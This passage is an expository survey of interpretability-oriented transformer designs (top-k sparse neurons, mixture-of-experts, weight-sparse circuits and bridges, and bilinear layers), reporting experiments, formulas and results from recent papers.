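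Researchers can also use the sparse neurons to observe polysemanticity arising in a model of real text. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the Sparse Transformer's 8,192-neuron middle layer. For each sparse neuron, they measured the average activity of each dense neuron when the sparse one was active. They also measured the average activity of each sparse neuron when a given dense one was active, and converted both sets of results into shares.

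About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of a typical sparse neuron's total, while about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of a typical dense neuron's. These numbers are consistent, because there are eight sparse neurons for every dense one, and $8 \times 20 = 160$. One dense neuron combined four unrelated sparse neurons, which responded to "own", "they", "together" and "upon". The dense neurons' weights resembled weighted averages of the corresponding sparse neurons' weights, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs.

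The superposition hypothesis predicts this result when a layer has too few neurons for its features. But the dense layer learned only to copy a sparse one, and a dense model trained directly on the stories might learn different features. The experiment therefore shows how compression can cause polysemanticity, but not whether it does so in ordinary models.

The known neurons can also be used to test whether sparse autoencoders find the right units. Korznikov and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the middle layer's output, with as many dictionary entries as the layer has neurons and the same sparsity. The neurons' own output vectors would therefore have made a perfect dictionary, but the closest dictionary direction to each of these vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.465. The average was 0.709 for a transcoder, which predicts a layer's output from its input. Good reconstruction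 therefore doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the units the network actually uses, which is an argument for making those units readable from the start.

### What the sparsity costs

The dense model with the same loss has $M = 4$, so the Sparse Transformer needs eight times the width, or 21 million MLP weights instead of 2.6 million. Top-k avoids only part of the extra computation. The layer has to calculate the inputs to all 8,192 neurons before it can find the eight largest, so only the second matrix multiplication can skip the inactive neurons. Even if it skips all of them, the sparse layer needs about four times as many multiplications as the narrower dense one.

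Korznikov and colleagues fitted a formula to the losses of all 35 models:

$$L = 1.696 \cdot M^{-0.038} \cdot K^{-0.015}$$

For $M = 32$ and $K = 8$, it gives

$$1.696 \times 32^{-0.038} \times 8^{-0.015} \approx 1.696 \times 0.877 \times 0.969 \approx 1.44$$

The measured loss was 1.466. Cutting $K$ from 64 to 8 multiplies the loss by $8^{0.015}$, and a wider layer can cancel this increase if $M$ grows by a factor of

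$$8^{0.015/0.038} \approx 2.3$$

This is encouraging, but it covers only the step from 64 active neurons to 8. Going from a dense layer to 8 active neurons took eight times the width. The formula also gives only a rough estimate of width, because loss changes slowly as layers widen. Its 1.7% error in loss at $M = 32$ and $K = 8$ is equivalent to changing the width by a factor of about 1.6. The formula must also fail for sufficiently wide layers, because it sets no lower limit on loss and text is never perfectly predictable.

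Dead neurons are a more immediate limit. A neuron that never ranks among the $K$ largest has no effect on the output, so it receives no gradient and can't improve. Korznikov and colleagues gave new random weights every 1,000 steps to neurons that almost never fired, but with $K = 8$, 3.5% of neurons were still dead at $M = 32$ and 22.9% at $M = 64$. Doubling the width therefore increased the number of working neurons by only about 60%.

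### Evidence from larger models

Transformers with ReLU already leave most neurons inactive, so top-k is less drastic than it sounds. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) found that about 3% of neurons were active on average in a trained T5-Base, a language model with 24 layers, and that larger models used a smaller share. They then trained models with the same MLP formula as the Sparse Transformer. In a T5 with three billion parameters, keeping only the 128 largest activations in each layer lowered accuracy by only about 0.3%.

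Most recent language models use gated layers with GELU or SiLU, which lack this natural sparsity. You, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Spark Transformer*, restored it in a model trained with the recipe for Google's Gemma-2. Simply adding top-k to GELU made the model worse, and sorting the activations could slow training tenfold. Their design uses part of the input to choose the neurons and the rest to compute values for the chosen ones alone, which avoids much of the first matrix multiplication. It replaces sorting with a threshold:

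$$\theta = \mathrm{mean}(x) + \mathrm{std}(x)\,Q(1 - k/d)$$

Here $d$ is the number of neurons and $Q$ gives the value below which a given share of a standard normal distribution lies. Keeping 8% of the neurons active requires a threshold about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. At this level, the model nearly matched Gemma-2 on standard benchmarks.

Faster approximate methods also make top-k practical without a new architecture. *A Faster Generalized Two-Stage Approximate Top-K* (2025) timed a training step for an MLP layer about the size of those in Gemma 2 9B. The step took 33 milliseconds with a dense layer, 89 with an earlier top-k method, and 38 with the new one.

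These models are far less sparse than the Sparse Transformer, which keeps 0.1% of its neurons active. In *On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations*, Asghari, Ram and Sinha (2026) found that a small transformer with 10% of its neurons active performed as well as one with ReLU. With 3% active, its perplexity, which measures uncertainty about the next token, rose by up to 4.6%. The increase was smaller in wider layers, which agrees with the trade-off in the Sparse Transformer. But they were aiming for efficiency and did not test whether the neurons became easier to understand.

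In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) studied interpretability in models with up to 24 layers. They applied top-k to the vectors passed from layer to layer, keeping the 64 largest values in all but the last two layers. Individual neurons responded to a narrower range of tokens than in ordinary models, and amplifying one of them steered the generated text towards the topic of work.

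In the largest model, sparsity raised perplexity from 9.33 to 11.63 and lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 64.1% to 32.6%. Most of these questions have four options, so the sparse model did little better than guessing. Takahashi and colleagues describe its accuracy as competitive, which is true on some of their benchmarks but not on this one. The residual stream carries information for every later layer, so restricting it may do more harm than restricting the neurons inside an MLP.

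### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model gets width and sparsity with less computation than top-k on single neurons. It replaces an MLP layer with many smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is equivalent to one very wide MLP in which whole blocks of neurons are zero. The model doesn't compute those inactive blocks.

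The paper that introduced MoE-X tested the idea on models that predict moves in written chess games, where the position on the board provides a known set of concepts. Coverage measures how well the best single neuron detects each property of the board, and reconstruction measures how well the neurons together recover the position. MoE-X uses ReLU inside its experts and a router that tends to select experts with few active neurons.

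| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Dense, SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The standard mixture of experts provided nearly all the gain in coverage. Switching its experts from GELU to ReLU raised reconstruction from 0.734 to 0.829, and the new router added only 0.011. However, ReLU did worse than GELU in the dense model, so sparse activations alone were not enough. In a separate experiment with top-k, moderate sparsity usually improved coverage, but the sparsest setting was not always the best. SoLU scored below GELU on both measures, whereas Elhage and colleagues found an improvement with human evaluators.

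The dense and mixture models used the same number of parameters per token, but the mixtures had four times as many neurons in total. Coverage takes the best neuron for each property, so a model with more neurons has more chances to score well.

A similar problem affects the best evidence from large models. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) tested how well a single neuron could detect each of 58 concepts in 12 existing models. Neurons in experts did better than those in dense models, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates about 6% of its experts, did better than Mixtral-8x7B, which activates 25%. But the study picked the best expert for each concept and tested it only on tokens the router had sent there, so the router had already partly sorted the tokens by concept.

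Readable neurons inside the experts also don't make the layer's output readable, because the experts' outputs add together in the same coordinates. Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, changed this by giving each of 768 experts one coordinate of the output to write to. Each token used 38 experts. To measure readability, a language model described each coordinate and rated how well the description fitted new passages. If $r$ is this rating and $q$ is the rating for a description borrowed from another coordinate, the specificity is

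$$\frac{r-q}{1-q}$$

This correction penalises descriptions vague enough to fit anything. The table also shows specificity after a random rotation, which replaces the coordinates with arbitrary directions.

| Model | Loss | Specificity | After rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.452 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 2.220 | 0.268 | 0.289 |
| Separate output coordinates | 2.417 | 0.523 | 0.384 |

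In the first two models, the output coordinates were no more readable than random directions, as we would expect without a privileged basis. Separate coordinates created a privileged basis, and scored about as well as a sparse autoencoder trained on the dense model, at 0.489. The model with separate coordinates also had a lower loss than the dense model at nearly equal computation. But it was much worse at predicting text than the standard mixture, which used slightly more computation and a third more parameters.

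### Robustness

In the closest test of a top-k transformer's robustness, Li and colleagues trained an image transformer that kept only the 128 largest activations in each layer. Top-k raised accuracy on photographs with added Gaussian noise from 39.5% to 42.3% and left accuracy on clean photographs almost unchanged, at 74.8%. However, random noise is a much weaker test than an adversarial attack, and k-winners-take-all networks had also looked robust until Tramèr and colleagues attacked them using averaged gradients.

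*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal, 2026) reports that inserting sparse autoencoders into trained language models reduced the median success rate of one strong jailbreak attack from 55% to 19%. The autoencoders were separate components added after training, so this result does not show whether training neurons under a top-k limit has a similar effect. None of the studies of top-k language models described above includes an adversarial attack. A convincing test would need attacks that work without reliable gradients.

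## Transformers with mostly zero weights

Top-k limits how many neurons can be active, but each neuron can still connect to every channel, or coordinate, of the residual stream. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) limits the connections instead, by training language models in which as few as one weight in a thousand is nonzero. On simple tasks, the circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with a similar loss, and people could draw some of them in full. But the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and a replication found that the method for extracting circuits can give misleading results.

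### Why fewer connections might help

A neuron in a dense transformer reads from and writes to every residual channel, so training can spread a concept over hundreds of channels without penalty. A neuron with only a few connections can't read a concept spread over that many channels. Using several neurons for one concept also becomes wasteful, because each neuron needs its own connections and their number is limited.

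Removing connections also makes it easier to tell which weights matter to the computation, which can be hard even when every feature is known. Features in a dense model interact through a residual stream with too few dimensions to keep them all perpendicular, so the weights can seem to connect two features that never occur together, and researchers can easily mistake these connections for part of the computation. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) calls them interference weights when they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

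In a weight-sparse model, a neuron that writes only to channel 5 has no direct connection to one that reads only from channel 9. In his post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao, who led the OpenAI work, considers this the big advantage of weight sparsity. The advantage depends on treating neurons and channels as features, so it weakens wherever a neuron or channel still mixes several concepts.

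### Training under a weight limit

Most of the models have eight layers and 2,048 residual channels, and were trained on Python code written by other OpenAI models. After each optimiser update, training keeps the same fraction of weights in every matrix, choosing those with the largest absolute values, and sets the rest to zero. This limits the $L_0$ norm, the number of nonzero entries. The optimiser still updates all the weights, so a weight at zero can return if an update makes it large enough to displace another.

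The model starts dense, and the limit on nonzero weights is tightened gradually, usually over the first half of training. Gao and colleagues also kept at least four nonzero weights for each neuron, to reduce the number of neurons that never activate.

The neurons use GELU, like those of many ordinary transformers. A further step called AbsTopK keeps the largest quarter of the values by magnitude and sets the rest to zero, so $(0.3, -2, 0.1, 1)$ becomes $(0, -2, 0, 0)$. The models apply it to the neurons, to the attention channels, and to whatever each layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Keeping a quarter of the values is a much milder limit than the one in the Sparse Transformer, where one neuron in a thousand is active. Some activation sparsity helped, but too much gave a worse combination of loss and circuit size.

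One part of the model stays dense, a table with an entry for every pair of tokens. The table adjusts the predictions based on the latest token, so the sparse weights don't have to store which token usually follows another.

### Finding and measuring circuits

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of Python. In one, it must close a list with "]" or "]]". In another, it must continue with ".add" or "+=", depending on whether a variable defined earlier holds a set or a string.

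A circuit consists of nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel, and an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. To find a small circuit, the researchers froze the weights, gave every node an on-off switch, and trained the switches to lower both the task loss and the number of nodes left on. A node that is off outputs its average value over the training data. The switches are step functions, so training them uses a surrogate gradient, as in spiking networks.

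The usual target was a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the correct token. Across a range of targets, circuits in the sparse model had roughly one sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss. Deleting only the circuit from the sparse model severely damaged the model's performance on the task.

However, counting edges favours sparse models. If 20 neurons read from the same 20 channels, a dense circuit has 400 edges, while a model with a tenth of the weights might have 40 edges between the same nodes. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) found this pattern in vision transformers after removing 70% or 90% of their weights. The circuits for recognising a class had about three and nine times fewer weights, respectively, than those in the dense model, but slightly more nodes. Zhang removed the weights after ordinary training and kept far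 more of them than Gao and colleagues did, so the result may not carry over to models trained to be sparse.

In a replication, *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) counted nodes instead of edges. Drori trained sparse models on short stories and compared their circuits with a dense model's on three language tasks. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of the tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and the reduction was smaller. The benefit therefore persists when nodes are counted, but it varies by task.

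### A circuit that closes strings

In Python, a string that opens with a single quote must close with a single quote, and the same goes for double quotes. The circuit that Gao and colleagues found for this rule has 12 nodes and nine edges:

1. The embedding of the token containing the opening quote writes to residual channels that distinguish single from double quotes.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read these channels. One is positive for either kind of quote, so it detects that a quote is present. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
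3. A later attention head finds the opening quote and copies its type to the end of the text. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, then averages the positions' values, giving more weight to better matches. In this head, the query is practically constant, the quote detector supplies the key, and the quote type supplies the value.
4. A positive result makes a closing double quote more likely, and a negative result makes a closing single quote more likely.

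For example, if the opening quote has a matching score of 5 and nine other tokens have scores of 0, the quote receives $e^5/(e^5+9)$, or 94%, of the attention. The head's output is then almost entirely the quote's type.

The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. The neurons and channels may therefore also do other things, but they have few enough connections that a person could check each one. One node in the circuit has the same meaning across the whole training set. It is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones, and near zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues selected this example and note that other nodes are less clear.

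They chose three circuits that looked simple and explained them in this way. Each took a researcher about a day, including removing unnecessary nodes by hand.

### Using a circuit to predict mistakes

The circuit for closing lists led to a stronger test. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages the detector's value over all the preceding text, and predicts "]]" if the average is high enough. This is an unreliable way to count brackets because the average also depends on the length of the text. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but the same two among 40 tokens give only 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 for a flat list with one bracket in ten tokens.

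Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would make mistakes on long nested lists, and it did. They also got it to close a flat list with "]]" by placing an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before the list. The full model made these errors, not just the extracted circuit, which is good evidence that the explanation describes something the model actually does. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists, so they may use a similar method, although other ways of counting could fail on long lists too.

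This circuit is harder to isolate than the one for quotes. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the simplified description omits other components that have another 1,217 connections. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace it without already knowing which task to look for.

### Can pruning invent a circuit?

Drori found that the pruning method can produce circuits that solve a task differently from the full model. In one test, the correct next word was defined as "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, a rule that makes no sense in English. Pruning still produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. A sensible task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about ten nodes. Pruning can apparently assemble a new computation from parts that serve other purposes by switching off selected parts.

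Other circuits solved real tasks using a different method from the full model. Given "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the model should continue with "him". Drori pruned using only sentences whose two names had different genders. A circuit can solve these either by choosing the pronoun that matches the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% when both names had the same gender, so it could not have relied on the second method. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that almost always failed on same-gender sentences.

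Normalisation may be part of the problem. Switching off nodes shrinks the values in the residual stream, and normalisation then enlarges what remains, so a few weak nodes can have a much larger effect than they originally did. When Drori fixed the scaling at its original level, the circuits became much larger. Zhang used a similar control, and without it the heavily pruned vision models would have seemed to have smaller circuits.

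These results apply less directly to the OpenAI circuits, because Drori set inactive nodes to zero instead of to their averages, as OpenAI did. Drori suspects that using averages gives more faithful circuits, but it also increased the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" to about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not meet the strictest tests of faithfulness, which would replace supposedly irrelevant values with values from other texts. Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about whether sparse training itself is promising.

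### Explaining individual weights

Sparse models can also be tested without pruning. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a short rule could describe when a single weight matters. They set the weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then read those passages and wrote up to 100 candidate rules, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".

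To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule held. If $C_0$ is the original loss, $C_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight, and $C_f$ the loss with the weight restored where rule $f$ holds, the recovery is

$$R(f) = 1 - \frac{C_f - C_0}{C_\varnothing - C_0}$$

Restoring the weight only where a good rule applies should recover nearly all of its effect, and restoring it everywhere else should recover almost none. The rule's score is the smaller of $R(f)$ and $1 - R(\text{not } f)$. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to at most half of the text. For the "import" rule, restoring the weight at those two words recovered 100% of its effect, and restoring it elsewhere recovered none.

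The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. In the last column, a weight counts only if its average score on ten new samples of text passes reliably.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

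The paper's abstract reports 12 to 31% for sparse models, but the figure is 10 to 15% on the strictest test. That is still far above the figure for dense models, and the ranking stayed the same when four different language models wrote the rules. Among the sparse weights with the largest effects on the loss, about a quarter passed.

Part of the difference may arise because a dense model spreads its computation across many more weights, so removing one often changes the loss too little to measure reliably. A weight can then score low even if it has a clear role. However, sparse weights still scored higher than dense weights with effects of similar size.

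The rules describe when a weight matters, but not what it does. Most check only the current token or its neighbours, so they can't express a condition such as "inside an open string". At least 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have explanations, but they count the zeros, which make up about 98–99% of the weights and need no explanation.

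### Width, capability and cost

When the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but raises the loss. Gao and colleagues found that widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same both lowered the loss and made circuits smaller. Doubling the width this way gives the model twice as many neurons with half as many connections each, and about four times as many places to put those connections. Training on more text helped less because it lowered the loss but generally made circuits larger.

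They could not extend these gains beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that the models are much smaller than frontier models and that large parts of their computation remain unexplained.

The estimate of 100 to 1,000 times more computation covers both training and use. Much of the inefficiency comes from hardware. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, so zeros scattered through a matrix save almost no time. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that multiply blocks perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the more flexible units that could skip the zeros perform about 60 trillion. Better software could make sparse models more efficient, but Gao and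 colleagues expect that they will never be as efficient as dense ones.

They therefore don't propose training frontier models this way. In the forum post *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao describes the main goal as a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3. Even that is a long way off, since GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, thousands of times as many as the largest sparse models that remained interpretable.

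### Bridges to existing models

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside an existing dense model and placed a pair of small converters, called a bridge, before each attention and MLP layer. In each bridge, an encoder converts the dense model's values into the sparse model's, and a decoder converts them back.

Training rewards accurate conversion and also runs mixtures of the two models. In some runs, the dense model processes the text up to some layer, the encoder converts the result, and the sparse model finishes the prediction. Other runs start in the sparse model and finish in the dense one. In both cases, the prediction should match that of the dense model alone. This pushes the two models to hold equivalent information at each layer.

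The researchers used a bridge to edit how a four-layer dense model represented the type of an opening quote. They changed one channel in the sparse model from its value for a double quote to its value for a single quote, then decoded the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar edit to a channel that detects lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except" had a weaker effect, making the dense model more likely to end a line with a colon.

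These edits show that the dense model has directions that correspond to the sparse model's channels and affect the dense model's output, but not that both models compute those values in the same way. To matter for deployed models, bridges would have to work at a far larger scale, and the sparse circuits would have to predict mistakes in the dense model that nobody had used to build the bridge. They would also have to capture rare behaviour, which has little effect on the average losses used in training but may matter most for safety.

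Gao and colleagues suggest saving computation by training a bridged model only on text related to one important behaviour, such as deception or refusal. It is unclear how readable the resulting circuits would be. In a comment on Gao's forum post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that a model's high-level goals presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

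Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each dense matrix $W$ in an existing model as a product $AB$ of two matrices with many zeros, which avoids training a second model. Each unit between $A$ and $B$ reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, so researchers can search for circuits among these units. When the team replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small and adjusted the remaining weights, the model reached a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model trained sparse from the start with the same number of nonzero weights.

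The new method used less than 1% as much text, not counting the text that originally trained GPT-2. On two of four tasks, removing the circuit from the model trained sparse did little or no harm, which suggests pruning had missed parts the model relied on. But only about 68% of that model's weights were zero and it had no limit on activations, so this was a weak test of OpenAI's approach. Yan and colleagues also found compact circuits after replacing one matrix in a model with 27 billion parameters, but they have not converted a whole model of that size.

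Dense models may also need less untangling than this work assumes. Arora and colleagues found compact circuits among the ordinary neurons of dense models, and Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that people can now understand most of those neurons directly.

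## Gated and bilinear layers

Most current language models have MLP layers that compute two linear maps, apply SiLU or GELU to one, and multiply the results. Removing the activation function but keeping the multiplication gives a bilinear layer, which researchers can analyse exactly from its weights alone. In models of up to about 500 million parameters, this change reduced performance little or not at all. But circuits in ordinary gated models are smaller than researchers had assumed, which weakens the case for redesigning the layer.

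### Multiplying two linear maps

An ordinary MLP layer expands its input with one matrix. A gated layer expands it with two, $W$ and $V$, and computes

$$P\,\big(\sigma(Wx) \odot Vx\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and $P$ projects the result back. The layer is called SwiGLU if $\sigma$ is SiLU, and GEGLU if it is GELU. The first factor acts as a gate on the second. For example, if $Vx$ gives a neuron the value 3, a SiLU gate with an input of 4 turns it into 11.8, while an input of −4 turns it into −0.2.

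*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) compared these layers by log-perplexity (lower is better) in a model that learned to fill in missing stretches of text. A gated layer has three matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the number of weights equal.

| Layer | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, ReLU | 1.677 |
| Ordinary, GELU | 1.679 |
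| Ordinary, SiLU | 1.683 |
| Gated, sigmoid | 1.663 |
| Gated, no activation (bilinear) | 1.648 |
| Gated, ReLU | 1.645 |
| Gated, SiLU (SwiGLU) | 1.636 |
| Gated, GELU (GEGLU) | 1.633 |

Changing the activation in an ordinary layer changed the result by at most 0.006, while gating improved the ReLU result by up to 0.044. Most of the improvement from gating came from the multiplication, since the bilinear layer, which has no activation function, achieved about 70% of SwiGLU's gain over ReLU.

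Shazeer offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". Queiruga (2026), in *Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$*, proposes that the product lets each neuron contribute a curve instead of a straight line. When small networks learned a one-dimensional curve, doubling the number of neurons cut the error to about a quarter with ReLU and about an eighth with a gated layer. The advantage disappeared on a dataset of house prices, and Queiruga cautions that it may not matter much in large models. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the success of gated layers as poorly understood.

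### Gated layers in current models

Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's own open model with gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. SiLU is the only component that all five share, but the comparison does not list gating. *Prox* (2026), a paper on making gated layers faster, calls SwiGLU the most widely adopted type and names Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. Google's Gemma 2 uses GEGLU, and Queiruga lists Gemma 3 among the models with gated layers. The leading closed models may differ, but their developers do not publish such details.

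### From a product to a quadratic form

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how to read a bilinear layer, $P(Wx \odot Vx)$. Neuron $a$ computes $(w_a\cdot x)(v_a \cdot x)$, where $w_a$ and $v_a$ are rows of $W$ and $V$. To study the output along some direction $u$, let $c_a$ be the strength with which neuron $a$ writes to that direction. The output is then

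$$\sum_a c_a\,(w_a\cdot x)(v_a\cdot x) = x^\top Q\,x, \qquad Q = \tfrac12\sum_a c_a\,\big(w_av_a^\top + v_aw_a^\top\big)$$

The entry $Q_{ij}$ describes how inputs $i$ and $j$ act together. Because $Q$ is symmetric, it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors $q_i$, which are directions that the matrix only stretches or flips. The factor for each direction is its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. In these terms, the output is

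$$x^\top Q\,x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(q_i\cdot x)^2$$

Each eigenvector is a pattern in the input, and its eigenvalue gives the size and sign of its effect. If only a few eigenvalues are large, a few patterns account for nearly all of the layer's output along $u$. A SwiGLU layer cannot be decomposed this way, because the factor that SiLU applies to each neuron changes with the input.

The simplest example is a layer that multiplies its two inputs, $x_1x_2$. Here $w = (1,0)$ and $v = (0,1)$, so

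$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvectors are $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalue $\tfrac12$, and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalue $-\tfrac12$. Substituting them gives

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac12\left(\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2 - \tfrac12\left(\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2$$

For the input $(3,2)$, this is $6.25 - 0.25 = 6$. For $(1,0)$, both terms are 0.25 and cancel, while $(1,1)$ gives 1. The pair of eigenvectors therefore works like a logical AND, giving a nonzero output only when both inputs are nonzero.

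The same function could also come from two neurons, one squaring the sum of the inputs and one squaring their difference, and $Q$ would be identical. The analysis therefore does not depend on how training divides the computation among neurons, and it works even when neurons are polysemantic. The eigenvectors may still mix several concepts, because they must be perpendicular and so cannot match features that overlap in superposition.

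Bilinear networks are harder to interpret when they are deep. A single bilinear layer computes only quadratic functions, however wide it is, so it isn't covered by the approximation theorem that Zhao restates, which excludes polynomial activations. Stacking layers removes this limit because each layer doubles the highest power of the input. But 12 layers can produce powers as high as 4,096, and such a polynomial has too many terms to list. The simple eigenvector analysis works for only one layer at a time.

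### Reading digits and attacking them

Pearce and colleagues first trained networks with one bilinear layer on MNIST. Each digit had only a few large eigenvalues, and their eigenvectors looked like parts of the digit. For the digit 5, the two most important eigenvectors detected the top stroke in different positions, and the next two detected the bottom curve. The leading eigenvectors of networks trained from different starting points had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit barely changed the accuracy.

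The patterns were this clear only when the network was trained on images with added random noise. Without the noise, the eigenvectors concentrated on stray pixels near the edges, a sign of overfitting. The patterns that a bilinear layer makes visible can still make little sense to a person.

Another experiment used a puzzle from an interpretability contest, in which contestants must discover the rule a network uses to label images. The network labels an image "true" if it resembles a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. In a bilinear network trained on the same task, one eigenvector dominated, and it looked like that picture of a 1. The task suits the method unusually well because a squared response is equally large for a pattern and its negative.

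Pearce and colleagues also used the weights to construct adversarial examples. Without using gradients or images, they computed a mask that strongly activated one eigenvector for the digit 3 while avoiding the leading eigenvectors of other digits. Adding the mask to images lowered accuracy much more than adding a shuffled copy did, and many of the errors were images classified as 3s. For a network trained without noise, they also built masks that changed only the edge pixels the network had overfitted to.

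This helps a defender find weaknesses but does not make the network robust. The slope of $x^2$ grows without limit, so a bilinear layer, like a SwiGLU layer, has no finite Lipschitz constant unless its input is bounded.

### A negation circuit in a language model

A middle layer of a language model has no obvious output directions to study, unlike a digit classifier, which has ten. Pearce and colleagues therefore trained sparse autoencoders and used their dictionary entries as the directions. In a six-layer model trained on TinyStories, one entry became active after words such as "not" and "never" in negative text, and made words such as "good" more likely.

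Its matrix $Q$ had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, similar to the eigenvalues ±½ of the product $x_1x_2$. A feature for negative sentiment activated both eigenvectors equally, so their contributions cancelled. When a negation was also present, the positive eigenvector dominated. The two eigenvectors together had a correlation of 0.66 with the entry's activation, so they capture the main idea but leave out a good deal. Pearce and colleagues chose this circuit because it was clear.

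They also looked at many entries in larger bilinear models, with 162 and 335 million parameters. Among inputs that activated an entry, two eigenvectors usually predicted the strength of the activation with a correlation above 0.75. The result depended heavily on the autoencoder. Training one for 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, even though its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The path from input to output can be computed directly from the weights, but these experiments still relied on a separate model trained on data to choose the outputs.

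### The performance cost

For small language models with about 30 million parameters, Pearce and colleagues measured the following losses.

| | Bilinear | Gated, ReLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

The SwiGLU model reached the bilinear model's loss with 6% less data, but each of its training steps took longer, so the two models had the same loss after equal training time. Faster software for SwiGLU could give it a lower loss for the same training time.

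Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, trained four models with about 500 million parameters and compared how soon they reached a loss of 3.0. Bilinear and SwiGLU layers performed about equally. Two of the models also replaced the softmax in attention with the product of two linear attention patterns, which makes more of the network polynomial. This version needed about 4% more data, although it also had about 10% more parameters. Allowing for such differences, Riggs estimates that the new attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax attention.

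Models about the size of GPT-2 Small did much worse with the polynomial designs. That might mean the gap closes with scale, but Riggs suspects the cause was the training settings, which other people had tuned for standard attention at that size. Neither study provides much evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

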